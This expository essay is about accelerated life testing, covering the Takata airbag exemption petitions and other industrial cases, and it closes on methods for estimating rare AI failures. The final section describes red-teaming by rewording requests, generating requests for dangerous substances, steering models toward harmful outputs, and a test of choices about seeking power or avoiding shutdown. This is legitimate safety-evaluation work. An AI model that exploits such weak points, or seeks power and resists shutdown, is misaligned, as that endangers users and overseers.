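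The engineer also needs a law that holds from the test conditions down to normal ones. Nobody knows such a law for AI systems, and even for well-studied materials the data seldom show which law is right. Escobar and Meeker describe a new mica insulation for generators with a design stress of 120 volts per millimetre. Engineers tested 75 pieces for up to 6,480 hours at five levels between 170 and 220 volts per millimetre. The fitted law made life proportional to voltage stress to the power of −9, which gives an acceleration factor of about 23 at the lowest test level. A power of −7 would give a factor of 11, and −11 would give 46. All 15 pieces at the lowest level survived the test, which was equivalent to about 17 years of normal use under the fitted law, but about 8 years under a power of −7 and 34 years under −11.

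The test has to include every stress that matters for the failure. Dry heat won't reveal corrosion that needs moisture, and heat and moisture together were important in ageing the recalled airbags. The effects of two stresses acting together may not simply multiply, which is why Meeker and colleagues warn about interactions.

Finally, the tested units have to resemble the ones customers will buy. Companies often run these tests before the factory is ready, on prototypes that skilled staff built carefully. A different glue or a shorter curing time in mass production can introduce a failure mode the prototypes didn't have.

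### Masked failure modes

A test can meet most of these conditions and still miss the failure that matters because a different failure occurs first. Engineers call the hidden failure a masked failure mode.

Take an imaginary part that can fail in two ways. Its internal bond weakens, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, and its seal slowly starts to leak, with an activation energy of 0.4 eV. At 125°C the bond typically lasts 1,000 hours, and the seal would last 3,000 if the bond held out. The Arrhenius law then gives these typical lives at other temperatures:

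| Temperature | Life of the bond | Life of the seal | Usual cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125°C (test) | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | Bond |
| 105°C (test) | 2,900 hours | 5,600 hours | Bond |
| 85°C (test) | 9,800 hours | 11,000 hours | Bond |
| 55°C (use) | 78,000 hours | 36,000 hours | Seal |

The bond usually fails first at all three test temperatures. Its failures fit the Arrhenius law perfectly and predict a life of almost nine years at 55°C, but in use the typical part leaks after about four years.

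If the engineer plots the logarithm of life against 1/T, each failure mode appears as a straight line. The line for the bond is steeper because its activation energy is higher, and the two lines cross at about 81°C, just below the coldest test. All the engineer's data therefore come from temperatures at which the bond fails first.

Lifetimes vary from unit to unit, so in some parts the seal would leak first at 85°C. An engineer who opened every failed part could notice these leaks. But the typical part takes more than a year to fail at 85°C, so a company in a hurry has a strong reason to skip that test.

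Running more parts at 125°C would help little. If a bond fails after 1,000 hours, the engineer learns only that the seal lasted at least that long, which is equivalent to about 1.4 years of use at the seal's acceleration factor of 12. The engineer could learn more by testing seals separately, or by strengthening the bond in some test units so that the seals have time to fail. Both methods require somebody to suspect the seal beforehand.

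A complete product may have dozens of failure modes, each with its own acceleration factor, so no single factor applies to the whole product. This is a good reason to test components separately, and Meeker and colleagues list life tests on whole systems as another pitfall.

### How far to extrapolate

Meeker and Escobar (1998), in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, warned that the extrapolation in these tests raises serious concerns. In one test of springs, none ran for more than 5 million cycles, and the analysts wanted to estimate when a tenth of them would have failed under gentler conditions. The estimate was 900 million cycles under one assumed relationship between compression and life, and 84 million under another. The data favoured the first relationship but could not rule out the second, so the engineers had to rely on their experience with similar materials. Escobar and Meeker recommend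 repeating the analysis with different assumptions, and a cautious designer can use the shorter estimate.

A more complicated model may not help. In a related analysis, statisticians added an interaction between temperature and electric current because it fitted the test results better. The new model predicted that the product would fail sooner in normal use than it had under the harsh test conditions. Escobar and Meeker advise using simple models with the right general shape, and Meeker and colleagues warn against needlessly complex tests and analyses.

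Engineers disagree about how large an acceleration factor to believe. Escobar and Meeker quote Evans, who wrote in 1991 that a factor of 10 was reasonable but that much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". The factor of 78 in the worked example is much larger than the 10 that Evans thought reasonable. So is the factor of 491 that Escobar and Meeker themselves calculate for the metal layers of an electronic device, where experience with the failure mode suggested an activation energy of about 1.2 eV.

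ZVEI's *How to measure Lifetime for RV Step by Step* (2012), a guide from the German electrical industry association, gives the example of a failure that would take 12 years to appear in continuous use but appears after 15 hours of testing, an acceleration factor of about 7,000. For a part that works at 55°C and has an activation energy of 0.7 eV, heat alone would produce this factor only at about 240°C, which is hot enough to melt ordinary solder. Engineers might be able to justify such a factor for one simple structure whose physics they know well, perhaps if they raised the voltage as well as the temperature, but it would be very hard to justify for a finished product.

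Evans's limit is a rule of thumb and does not replace knowledge of the mechanism, since even a factor of 10 is wrong if the test has masked the important failure mode. He also argued that being "the only game in town" is not a good enough reason to rely on a test. Some products have failed early after apparently reassuring tests. Meeker (2016), in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, mentions a battery with a predicted life of 70 years that began causing trouble within six years of its design.

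### How drug regulators cap the extrapolation

Drug regulators accept accelerated ageing tests, but the shelf life they allow depends on how long the company has stored the product under ordinary conditions. The main rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and the pharmaceutical industry. According to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH Q1A (R2) Stability testing of new drug substances and drug products*, the guideline defines the stability data a company needs to register a new drug.

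For a drug that patients keep at room temperature, the company stores samples at 25°C and 60% relative humidity, or at 30°C and 65%, and needs at least 12 months of results from them when it applies for approval. It also stores samples for six months at 40°C and 75% humidity. If these samples change significantly, for example by losing 5% of their active ingredient, a company that chose 25°C for the long study has to add tests at 30°C and 65%.

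By the Arrhenius formula, six months at 40°C would represent about 22 months at 25°C with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, and about 13 months with 0.4 eV. Whichever figure the company prefers, the guideline limits its claim according to how much long-term data it has. Qalitex's *ICH guidelines for stability testing*, a commercial guide for manufacturers, gives the maximum shelf life as twice the period of long-term data or that period plus 12 months, whichever is shorter, and only if the statistics support it. A company with 12 months of data can therefore claim no more than 24 months, and one with 24 months of data no more than 36. It must also continue the long-term study after approval until the results cover the whole shelf life. Under a similar rule, a chip maker could not claim a life of nine years from six weeks of oven testing.

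ICH has been revising these rules. Its council endorsed a draft, *Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), on 11 April 2025 and opened it for consultation. The draft combines five existing guidelines and adds new subjects, including stability modelling, as Eglovitch (2025) reported in *ICH releases overhauled stability guideline for consultation*. FDA announced the US version that June in *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025) as a draft "not for implementation", and still listed it as a draft in February 2026. A company can use the draft to see where the rules may be going, but it doesn't replace the existing requirements.

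### Sterile packaging and the rule of two

Makers of sterile medical packaging can rely more heavily on accelerated results at first. Their packaging has to keep microbes away from a device until someone opens the package, often years later. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Accelerated Aging of Sterile Barrier Systems and Medical Devices* (F1980, 2021) is the usual reference for testing how the packaging ages.

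Manufacturers who follow F1980 commonly simplify the Arrhenius formula by assuming that ageing speeds up by a fixed factor, Q10, for every 10°C rise in temperature. The acceleration factor is then AF = Q10^((T_test − T_use)/10). Q10 is usually 2. For a product stored at 25°C and tested at 55°C, AF is 2³, or 8, so about 46 days of testing represent one year of storage. F1980 discourages test temperatures above 60°C because many plastics then change in ways that don't happen on a shelf.

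An acceleration factor of 8 between 25°C and 55°C corresponds to an activation energy of about 0.58 eV. If the true value is 0.4 eV, the factor is only about 4, and the 46-day test represents six months of storage instead of a year. If the true value is 0.7 eV, the factor is about 12 and the test is longer than it needs to be.

F1980 deals with this uncertainty mainly by requiring real-time data later. Until those data are available, a manufacturer can treat accelerated results as sufficient evidence for an expiry date (ASTM, 2021). A company can therefore sell a package with a three-year expiry date before anyone has stored one for three years, while other samples age on its shelves. If those samples fail after two years, some of the packages will already be in hospitals. Ageing tests cover only loss of integrity over time, so the company needs separate tests for shipping and handling damage.

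The value of 2 is now in dispute. ASTM's proposed *Revision of F1980-21 Standard Guide for Accelerated Aging of Sterile Barrier Systems* (opened March 2025) calls using it a scientific mistake. According to the proposal, the value comes from measurements well above the temperature at which the polymers change from stiff to rubbery, and is unnecessarily conservative at room temperature. ASTM still listed the 2021 edition as active in May 2026. If the proposal is right about a particular plastic, manufacturers could safely shorten their tests for it. But plastics have different activation energies, so a higher standard value could leave other packages undertested. A manufacturer can avoid relying on a standard value by measuring how its own material ages at several temperatures.

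## Cases of late failure and disputed ageing tests

An airbag inflator may sit unused in a car for 15 years and must then fill the bag within about a twentieth of a second. Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold tens of millions of inflators that worked normally when new but became dangerous with age because heat and moisture slowly damaged their propellant. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's ruling *General Motors LLC, Denial of Consolidated Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Defect* (2020) reports at least 30 deaths worldwide from these inflators by November 2020, 18 of them in the United States. The US recalls covered more than 60 million inflators in vehicles from 19 manufacturers.

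### How the Takata inflators aged

An inflator burns propellant to make gas. In 2000 Takata introduced a propellant based on ammonium nitrate, which gave more gas for its size but is more sensitive to moisture than most alternatives. HRB Research, the firm of the propellant chemist Harold Blomquist, described the damage in a report for the agency. Each day, when a hot car cools, the pressure inside the inflator drops and a minute amount of humid air leaks in through the seals. As moisture builds up over the years, small crystals in the propellant merge into larger ones and leave gaps that grow into pores and cracks. Cracked propellant has more surface to burn, so it can make gas faster than the vents release it. The pressure inside normally peaks at 35 to 57 megapascals (MPa). Above about 90 MPa the steel housing may burst and throw metal fragments at the people in the car.

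The US industry standard for inflators, which General Motors (GM) and some other carmakers adopted voluntarily, forbids any rupture during testing. It also requires the propellant to keep its strength through a series of simulated environmental stresses, and calls for extra evidence of stability if the propellant contains ammonium nitrate. The industry expects an inflator to keep meeting the standard for as long as it stays in a car. Laboratory results can support this expectation only if the simulated stresses damage the propellant in the same way as years in a parked car in Florida.

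The propellant in Takata's airbag inflators is difficult to age realistically in a test. Inflators recovered from cars contained moisture equal to only 0.05% to 0.3% of the propellant's weight. According to HRB Research, adding too much moisture causes failures that don't happen in cars, while adding too little causes no measurable damage. But the difficulty of the tests is only partly to blame, because Takata also gave carmakers false test reports, over which it pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States in 2017.

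After the first ruptures, in 2007 and 2008, investigators correctly found that some propellant had left the factory with too low a density, and the recalls of the next few years covered those batches. In 2013 passenger-side inflators began to rupture too, and investigators found ruptures in units with no identifiable manufacturing fault, first in Puerto Rico and south Florida. Bad manufacture had caused the early ruptures, and wear-out caused similar-looking ones years later. NHTSA says that in the hottest and most humid regions the risk first appears after more than ten years in service.

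Takata eventually collected inflators from recalled cars and fired, dissected or scanned them. By July 2018 it had results for more than 387,000. In many designs fewer than 1% ruptured, but in the worst combinations of inflator and vehicle about 5% did. If one aged inflator in 100 ruptures, a laboratory has to fire about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing a rupture.

### General Motors' 35-year test

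GM had fitted Takata inflators to about 5.9 million pickup trucks and sport utility vehicles of model years 2007 to 2014. An agreement with the agency required Takata to declare defective all its front inflators that used ammonium nitrate without a drying agent, which obliged GM to recall the vehicles. Between 2016 and 2019 GM filed four petitions for an exemption, arguing that the defect was "inconsequential" to safety in these vehicles. It said its inflators had thinner propellant wafers, larger vents and better seals than others, and that the vehicles' large cabins and sun-absorbing glass kept the inflators cooler.

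GM's main evidence came from an ageing study by Orbital ATK, a rocket manufacturer. Takata built new inflators for the study, including the two types in GM's trucks, known as YD and YP, and a third type from the Pontiac Vibe, a car whose inflators had a record of ruptures. Some received no extra moisture, others about as much as the dampest tenth of inflators in the hot and humid states, and others twice the highest level ever measured in a GM inflator. The laboratory then heated and cooled them in four-hour cycles, with peaks of 50°C, 60°C or 70°C. By June 2018 it had completed 1,960 cycles, and no inflator of either GM type had ruptured when fired.

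GM counted every 56 cycles as one year in Miami, so the whole test represented 35 years. The cycles take about 327 days to run, which gives an acceleration factor of about 39. NHTSA understood 56 to be the number of days a year when Miami is hotter than 90°F (32°C). GM had therefore assumed that the propellant did not age on the other 309 days, although many inflators had deteriorated and ruptured after exposure to lower temperatures. If each cycle represented one ordinary day instead, the test would cover only 5.4 years. That is probably too pessimistic, because every cycle reached the peak temperature and most days do not, but the result depends heavily on how many cycles are counted as a year.

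The agency also doubted that GM could simulate a day in four hours without changing the damage. GM had evidence that the air pressure inside and outside an inflator evens out within about two hours. According to HRB Research, GM assumed that moisture would also have time to spread through the propellant.

More seriously, the damage in the laboratory didn't match the damage in cars. The wafers swelled and became less dense, as they do in use, but they did not develop the pores and cracks that make old propellant burn too fast. Even wafers that had swollen past the size at which fast burning usually begins produced no rise in pressure. More cycles of the same test could not have shown when ruptures would start.

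GM calculated that if its inflators had been as prone to rupture as the Vibe's in the same study, the chance of seeing no ruptures among them would have been 1 in 499 billion. The calculation implies that some of the Vibe inflators did rupture, so the test was capable of making inflators fail. It supports GM's claim that its inflators were better than the Vibe's under those conditions, although the Vibe's type was among the worst that Takata made. It does not show how long GM's inflators would last in a truck.

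### A margin of half a degree

Orbital ATK used the study to build a computer model of the risk. For each inflator type and temperature range, the model gave the chance that an inflator would rupture if it deployed after 30 years. GM's figures for the most extreme conditions were:

| Peak temperature in the vehicle | YD inflator | YP inflator |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60°C | 0% | 0% |
| 60°C to 65°C | 0.87% | 12% |
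| Above 65°C | 66% | 99% |

GM placed all its trucks in the first row. HRB Research reports that GM's measurements in Miami had found a peak of 55.0°C in a Suburban and 59.5°C in a Silverado. The Silverado was therefore half a degree below the row in which one YP deployment in eight would end in a rupture. The measurements were not precise enough to support that distinction. GM recorded a peak of 68°C for the Vibe, while another laboratory working for Takata measured 63°C for the same model. GM had also tested only two of the twelve truck models in its petition, and at most a few vehicles of each. NHTSA noted that GM's own data seemed to put at least one truck in a higher temperature range.

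The model could not reliably detect small risks either. If the true risk were 1 in 100,000, there would be about a 73% chance of seeing no ruptures in its 32,000 simulated deployments. The agency added that the model mixed mild and severe conditions, so its output described a roughly average inflator, but the hottest and dampest inflators were the dangerous ones.

### What GM's clean record could prove

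Takata had also fired more than 4,200 inflators taken from GM's trucks, and none had ruptured. GM estimated that another 66,894 had deployed in crashes without a reported rupture.

The 4,200 tests without a rupture give a 95% upper bound of about one rupture in 1,400 deployments, by the rule of three. That bound applies to inflators of the ages tested, which averaged 8.6 years for one type and 9.5 for the other, and the agency expected ruptures to begin at greater ages. The crash estimate gives a bound of about 1 in 22,000, but it combines deployments in new and old trucks. Some ruptures may also have gone unreported, especially if the passenger seat was empty.

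NHTSA objected that 4,200 inflators were only 0.07% of the fleet, and contrasted this with another maker's pickup, for which Takata had tested 1.81% and found one rupture. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number tested. Testing 4,200 at random gives almost the same bound on the failure rate for a fleet of 6 million as for one of 100,000. NHTSA had better reason to ask how old the inflators were and whether 4,200 was enough to find a rare failure.

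Takata fired too few GM inflators to rule out the rupture rate seen in a very similar one. Another carmaker's inflator, almost identical to GM's YP type and used at similar temperatures, had ruptured once in 6,771 tests. About 60% of the GM inflators that Takata fired, or roughly 2,500, were of the YP type. If they ruptured at the same rate, the chance of seeing no rupture among them would still have been about 69%.

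The pressure readings were more informative than the count of ruptures, because they could show deterioration before anything burst. In January 2018 a YP inflator from Texas, about ten years old, reached 91 MPa. GM argued that it belonged to an earlier version of the design, which was already under recall. The agency replied that both versions had the same wafers, vent area and surroundings. Three other inflators from GM's trucks reached 57.03, 57.7 and 61.7 MPa, just above the normal range. The lowest of these readings prove little, since according to HRB Research about one normal inflator in 1,000 may exceed its maximum expected pressure. Chance can't plausibly explain the 91 MPa reading, which was within 10% of the pressure at which that type bursts.

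GM estimated that a YP inflator had at most a 1 in 3.4 million chance of ever rupturing with somebody in the passenger seat, and a YD inflator at most 1 in 50 million. The agency complained that GM had given no figure for the whole fleet and no margins of error. Even if all 5.9 million vehicles had the riskier type, GM's estimate would imply fewer than two such ruptures in total. The accuracy of the estimate therefore mattered more than the size of the fleet, and it depended on the ageing study, the temperature measurements and the model.

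NHTSA refused the petition in November 2020. It said that GM needed "extraordinarily robust and persuasive evidence" to show that people could ignore a defect of this kind. It knew of only three earlier petitions about defects, and had granted one, which concerned a misprinted weight on a motorcycle label. The agency found that GM had not proved its case, but it did not find that the inflators would rupture by any particular age. At that time it knew of no rupture in one of GM's inflators, on the road or in a test. Because the recall takes the inflators out of the trucks, nobody is likely to learn from ordinary use whether they would have lasted 35 years.

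### Ford and Mazda

Two months later, NHTSA turned down Ford. *Ford Motor Company; Denial of Petition for Inconsequentiality* (2021) covered about 3.04 million vehicles whose driver-side inflators contained calcium sulfate, a drying agent. Ford had better reason than GM to expect its inflators to last, because the drying agent keeps moisture away from the propellant at first, but it had less evidence from ageing tests because it had not artificially aged any of these inflators. It relied on dissections, 1,460 test firings and a model from Northrop Grumman, which had bought Orbital ATK.

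Ford projected no ruptures for at least 26 years, even in the worst conditions. For the hottest kind of vehicle and the harshest 1% of use in Miami, the model predicted a 1 in 10,000 chance of rupture after about 25.6 years. But three inflators from Ford vehicles, between 10 and 13 years old, had already reached pressures between 60 and 70 MPa. Ford had also said that the propellant tablets became dangerous at a density of about 1.64 grams per cubic centimetre and that those it had examined were well above this. Later results included tablets below that density, one at 1.62.

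Ford told the agency that studying inflators before about 16 to 18 years in service would yield no meaningful information about ageing. If so, its service record was weaker evidence that the design would last, because more than a thousand normal firings of younger inflators were to be expected whether or not it would. Northrop Grumman had found that the drying agent seemed to be largely saturated after eight years. An inflator might therefore look almost new for most of a decade and then begin to age like one without a drying agent. The agency criticised one of Ford's other projections for apparently assuming that deterioration would continue at a constant rate.

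The sample also included many inflators unlikely to show damage. Of the 196 that Northrop Grumman analysed, more than a quarter had never been in a car, and 55 came from Michigan, where the agency would not expect the propellant to deteriorate. Ford's forecast of 0.063 ruptures by the 26th year covered only 114,393 vehicles in Florida, less than 4% of the total. Applying the Florida rate to all 3.04 million vehicles would give about 1.7 ruptures, which is probably too high because most states are cooler and drier. As with GM, the larger doubt was about the model, which did not fit the results from real inflators.

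Mazda's petition concerned 5,848 pickup trucks, which Ford had designed and built on the same platform as its Ranger. NHTSA's *Mazda North American Operations; Denial of Petition for Inconsequentiality* (2021) records that Takata had not tested any inflators from Mazda vehicles. Mazda argued that the Ranger's results applied to its trucks because the inflators were the same. The agency accepted the similarity and refused the petition for largely the same reasons as Ford's, since relying on the Ranger's favourable results meant accepting the unfavourable ones too.

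### Batteries, hip implants and solar panels

The Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries failed early in service. Before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Its tests had found no sign that a failing cell would set off neighbouring cells or start a fire. In January 2013 two batteries failed nine days apart, one in an aircraft parked at Boston and the other in flight over Japan. The US National Transportation Safety Board said that the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours by then. At Boeing's predicted rate, the chance of two or more failures in that many hours was no more than about 1 in 20,000.

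The board's final report, in 2014, traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one cell, which caused overheating that spread through the battery. Boeing had assumed that no short circuit in service would be more severe than those its engineers created in tests. The board criticised Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission. The aircraft had been in airline service for less than a year and a half, so the error lay in the calculated failure rate, not in a forecast of ageing.

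Makers of metal-on-metal hip implants, in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup, relied on simulators that move the joint through millions of steps. In these machines, the metal joints wore much less than joints with a plastic lining. DePuy's ASR XL hip was cleared for sale in the United States as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, a route that usually involves no clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after the National Joint Registry for England and Wales found that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL had needed another operation within five years, as had about 12% of those with a related ASR implant that resurfaces the bone instead of replacing it. The rate for conventional hips was typically a few per cent.

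The simulators had mostly reproduced steady walking on a well-placed cup. Surgeons can't place every cup perfectly. When a cup sits too steeply, the ball presses on its rim and squeezes out the lubricating fluid, and wear rises sharply. The ASR's shallow cup made this more likely. The metal debris then damaged the surrounding tissue, which a wear simulator can't show. The argument from similarity also failed, because a small difference in cup shape had a large effect in the body.

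Buyers commonly expect a solar panel to last 25 years. Each panel has a plastic backsheet that insulates the electrical parts and keeps out water. From about 2010, some manufacturers used backsheets made of polyamide, a type of nylon. Panels with these sheets passed the standard qualification tests, which include 1,000 hours at 85°C and 85% relative humidity, but many of the sheets cracked within several years outdoors.

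The standard tests apply most stresses separately, often to different panels, and expose the back of the panel to little ultraviolet light. Outdoors, sunlight makes the plastic brittle while daily heating and cooling strain it. Researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory later reproduced the cracks by exposing small panels to light, heat, moisture and mechanical load together. The qualification tests were designed to catch early failures and did not predict a lifetime, so treating a pass as evidence of 25 years' service was part of the mistake.

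### Why failures are a biased sample

Each of these cases proves that a particular gap existed between a test or prediction and real use. An engineer who reads about the backsheets, for example, can check whether a new test combines sunlight with mechanical load. The cases cannot show how often ageing tests mislead, because investigators chose them for the failure or dispute. Suppose ten products fail early after passing their tests, and each failure leads to a published investigation. The ten reports would read the same whether 20 products had passed or 20,000, although the tests would have misled engineers half the time in the first case and once in 2,000 in the second.

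Successful predictions rarely attract an investigation. TRW, a competitor of Takata, also sold an airbag inflator with ammonium nitrate propellant. Its vents opened wider as the pressure rose, and TRW allowed only a hundredth of the leakage that Takata did. HRB Research reports that the oldest of these inflators had been in cars for about 20 years without a known rupture. Blomquist, who had worked on the design, described it in a report about Takata's failures. Without those failures, few people outside the industry would have had reason to hear of it.

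The bias can also hide failures. Some products leave service before they wear out, and some late failures look like accidents or ordinary breakdowns, so nobody connects them with the original test. To find out how often the tests work, researchers would need to list products when they pass and follow all of them, including those that never fail. Joint registries do something similar for implants. Takata's file came closer to this than a collection of accident reports would, because it included hundreds of thousands of inflators that had not ruptured, but it covered only one company's products. Even a complete list of approved products would omit the weak designs that companies dropped after an ageing test, which also count as successes for the test.

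## Tests that stand in for long use of an AI system

A fixed model version doesn't age, so a test can't wear it out faster with heat or heavy use. It can still fail for the first time after months in service, because many of its failures happen only by chance or when a particular request, situation or sequence of steps comes along. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get a thousand safe answers and then a dangerous one. An accelerated test has to supply these opportunities for failure sooner than ordinary use would.

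Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving dangerous advice in any conversation. The chance of seeing this at least once in 10,000 test conversations is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. At 100 million conversations a day, it happens about 100 times a day. By the rule of three, 10,000 test conversations without a failure rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, or about 30,000 failures a day at that volume. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, so such volumes are realistic.

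To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the developer needs about 3 million test conversations and a reliable way to check them all. The developer can run thousands at the same time, so money is the main limit on the number. It is harder to make the test conversations resemble the ones people will have later.

### Simulated driving with more danger

A simulator that imitates ordinary driving spends nearly all its time on uneventful miles, a problem that *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) calls the "curse of rarity". Engineers can make the simulated traffic more dangerous and correct for it afterwards. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) alters the probability distributions that describe how other drivers change lanes, to produce riskier manoeuvres. It searches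 for the alteration that gives the most precise results, then converts the resulting crashes back into a rate for normal driving. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) does the same by changing how the car in front accelerates and brakes.

The conversion uses importance sampling, which weights each crash by how much more or less often its scenario occurs on the road than in the test:

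estimated crash rate = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here n is the number of tests, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashed in scenario xᵢ and 0 if it didn't. Scenario xᵢ has probability p(xᵢ) in real driving and q(xᵢ) in the test.

Suppose one lane change in 10,000 is dangerous, and the car crashes in 1% of the dangerous ones and in none of the others. The true rate is one crash per million lane changes. If the engineer makes half the simulated lane changes dangerous, 10,000 tests produce about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, which is one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million lane changes to produce as many crashes.

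The test speeds up the arrival of dangerous situations, here by a factor of 5,000. The weight has the same role as the Arrhenius law in heat tests. The arithmetic is exact, but it assumes that p describes real roads. If one lane change in 2,000 is dangerous, rather than one in 10,000, the estimate is five times too low. The test must also include every scenario that could lead to a crash, a condition set out in *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022). If half of all crashes involve something the simulator never generates, the estimate will settle at half the true rate however long the test runs.

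A scenario that the engineer wrongly considers safe causes a less obvious problem. Suppose the car also crashes in one ordinary lane change in a million, which doubles the true rate. The 5,000 ordinary lane changes in the test have only a 0.5% chance of including such a crash, so the estimate will usually be half the true rate. If one occurs, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 100 times the true rate. The method is right on average, but a single run is unreliable. This is one reason importance sampling may not settle on an accurate value when the number of tests is strictly limited, as *Few-Shot Scenario Testing* warns. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) noted that it was still hard to choose a good q for complex scenarios, where many things vary at once.

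### Searching for failures on purpose

In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, people or another language model look for inputs that make the system do something forbidden, rewording a request until one version works. This finds weak points faster than ordinary use would, but it isn't meant to imitate ordinary use. It resembles HALT, a harsh hardware test that shows what breaks but doesn't measure how long the hardware will last.

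To get a rate from such a search, the tester would have to assume that failures that are hard to find are also rare in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A search can turn up failures too unlikely to occur in practice, and it can miss more likely ones by covering the wrong inputs. Thousands of people could also copy an input the day after someone posts it online, even if it took a specialist three weeks to find and might never occur by chance.

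OpenAI's own data suggest that a model's results on difficult prompts are a weak guide to its behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined 13 cases in which some kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after the release of a new model. Tests on "challenging prompts", taken from real use because they had made earlier models misbehave, correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, about as well as tossing a coin. Replaying a representative sample of past conversations with the new model correctly predicted it in 12. Thirteen cases are few, and the company was testing its own method, but the comparison was with prompts that OpenAI was using in release decisions.

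### From a small sample to a large deployment

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing. For each test request, they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives the forbidden output when sent that request once. These estimates are informative even if every answer in the test was safe, much as the dimming of an LED helps engineers estimate its life before it fails.

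A large deployment will include riskier requests than a small test. Let p be the elicitation probability of the riskiest request in n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the score −ln(−ln p) should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of n once n is large enough. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger n.

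Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 1 in 1,000,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. This tenfold increase in requests lowers −ln p by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend is a straight line on a log-log plot, each further tenfold increase lowers −ln p by another third. The forecast probability is then about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

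In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 requests as the test and between 10,000 and 90,000 others to represent deployment. In most of the experiments, they saved computing time by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although many other answers would have been just as harmful.

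Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, that figure was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being switched off, under many different background instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

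The method speeds up only the growth in the number of requests, and its forecast assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. That was true in these experiments because the researchers drew both sets from one pool. The extrapolation also covered at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 10,000 test conversations to 100 million a day takes four.

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by brute force takes a large number of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced that number with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weight can be calculated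 exactly because a language model computes a probability for every word it produces.

The researchers tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Estimates from importance sampling generally matched the brute-force estimates using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

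But the risk depended heavily on wording. For one hateful request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama rose from about 1.4 in 10 million to 1.4 in 1,000 when another model rephrased the request without changing its meaning. Ten thousand ordinary samples are far too few to check the smaller figure, but the researchers confirmed that the riskiest rephrasings produced harmful answers sooner in ordinary sampling.

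The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues, published in October 2026, does not require an altered model. It has the model generate many answers to one request in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end badly. It then copies answers in groups with few, drops some from groups with many, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but bad grouping makes it noisier. The developer can reuse the same samples if it later changes its definition of a harmful answer.

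Both methods use the model's internal activity, so an outsider who can only send it messages can't apply them as they stand. They also cover only part of the problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats rare inputs and rare outputs as separate lines of research, and a failure rate in use depends on both. The rate is the sum, over all requests, of each request's share of conversations multiplied by its chance of causing a failure. Better sampling improves only the estimate of that chance.

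### Long tasks and long conversations

Some failures appear only after many steps. An AI agent that writes software may take hundreds of actions, and a mistake in the tenth may do no harm until the three-hundredth. Developers can test for such failures by giving the agent a long task in a simulated workplace, or by having another model play the user for hundreds of turns. A simulated user replies immediately, so a month's worth of conversation can take an hour.

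Simulating a month of use in less time is much like running a washing machine all day to wear out its bearings. Both tests assume that the pace of use makes no difference. The simulation also leaves out changes in users' habits and connected software that can happen over a real month.

If every step carries the same independent risk of failure, short tests are enough to predict how often long tasks will fail. At one failure in 1,000 steps, a 100-step task fails about 10% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 63%. But if small errors accumulate, the risk per step rises, and a failure rate forecast from short tasks will be too low for long ones. The tester needs long tasks to tell which is happening.

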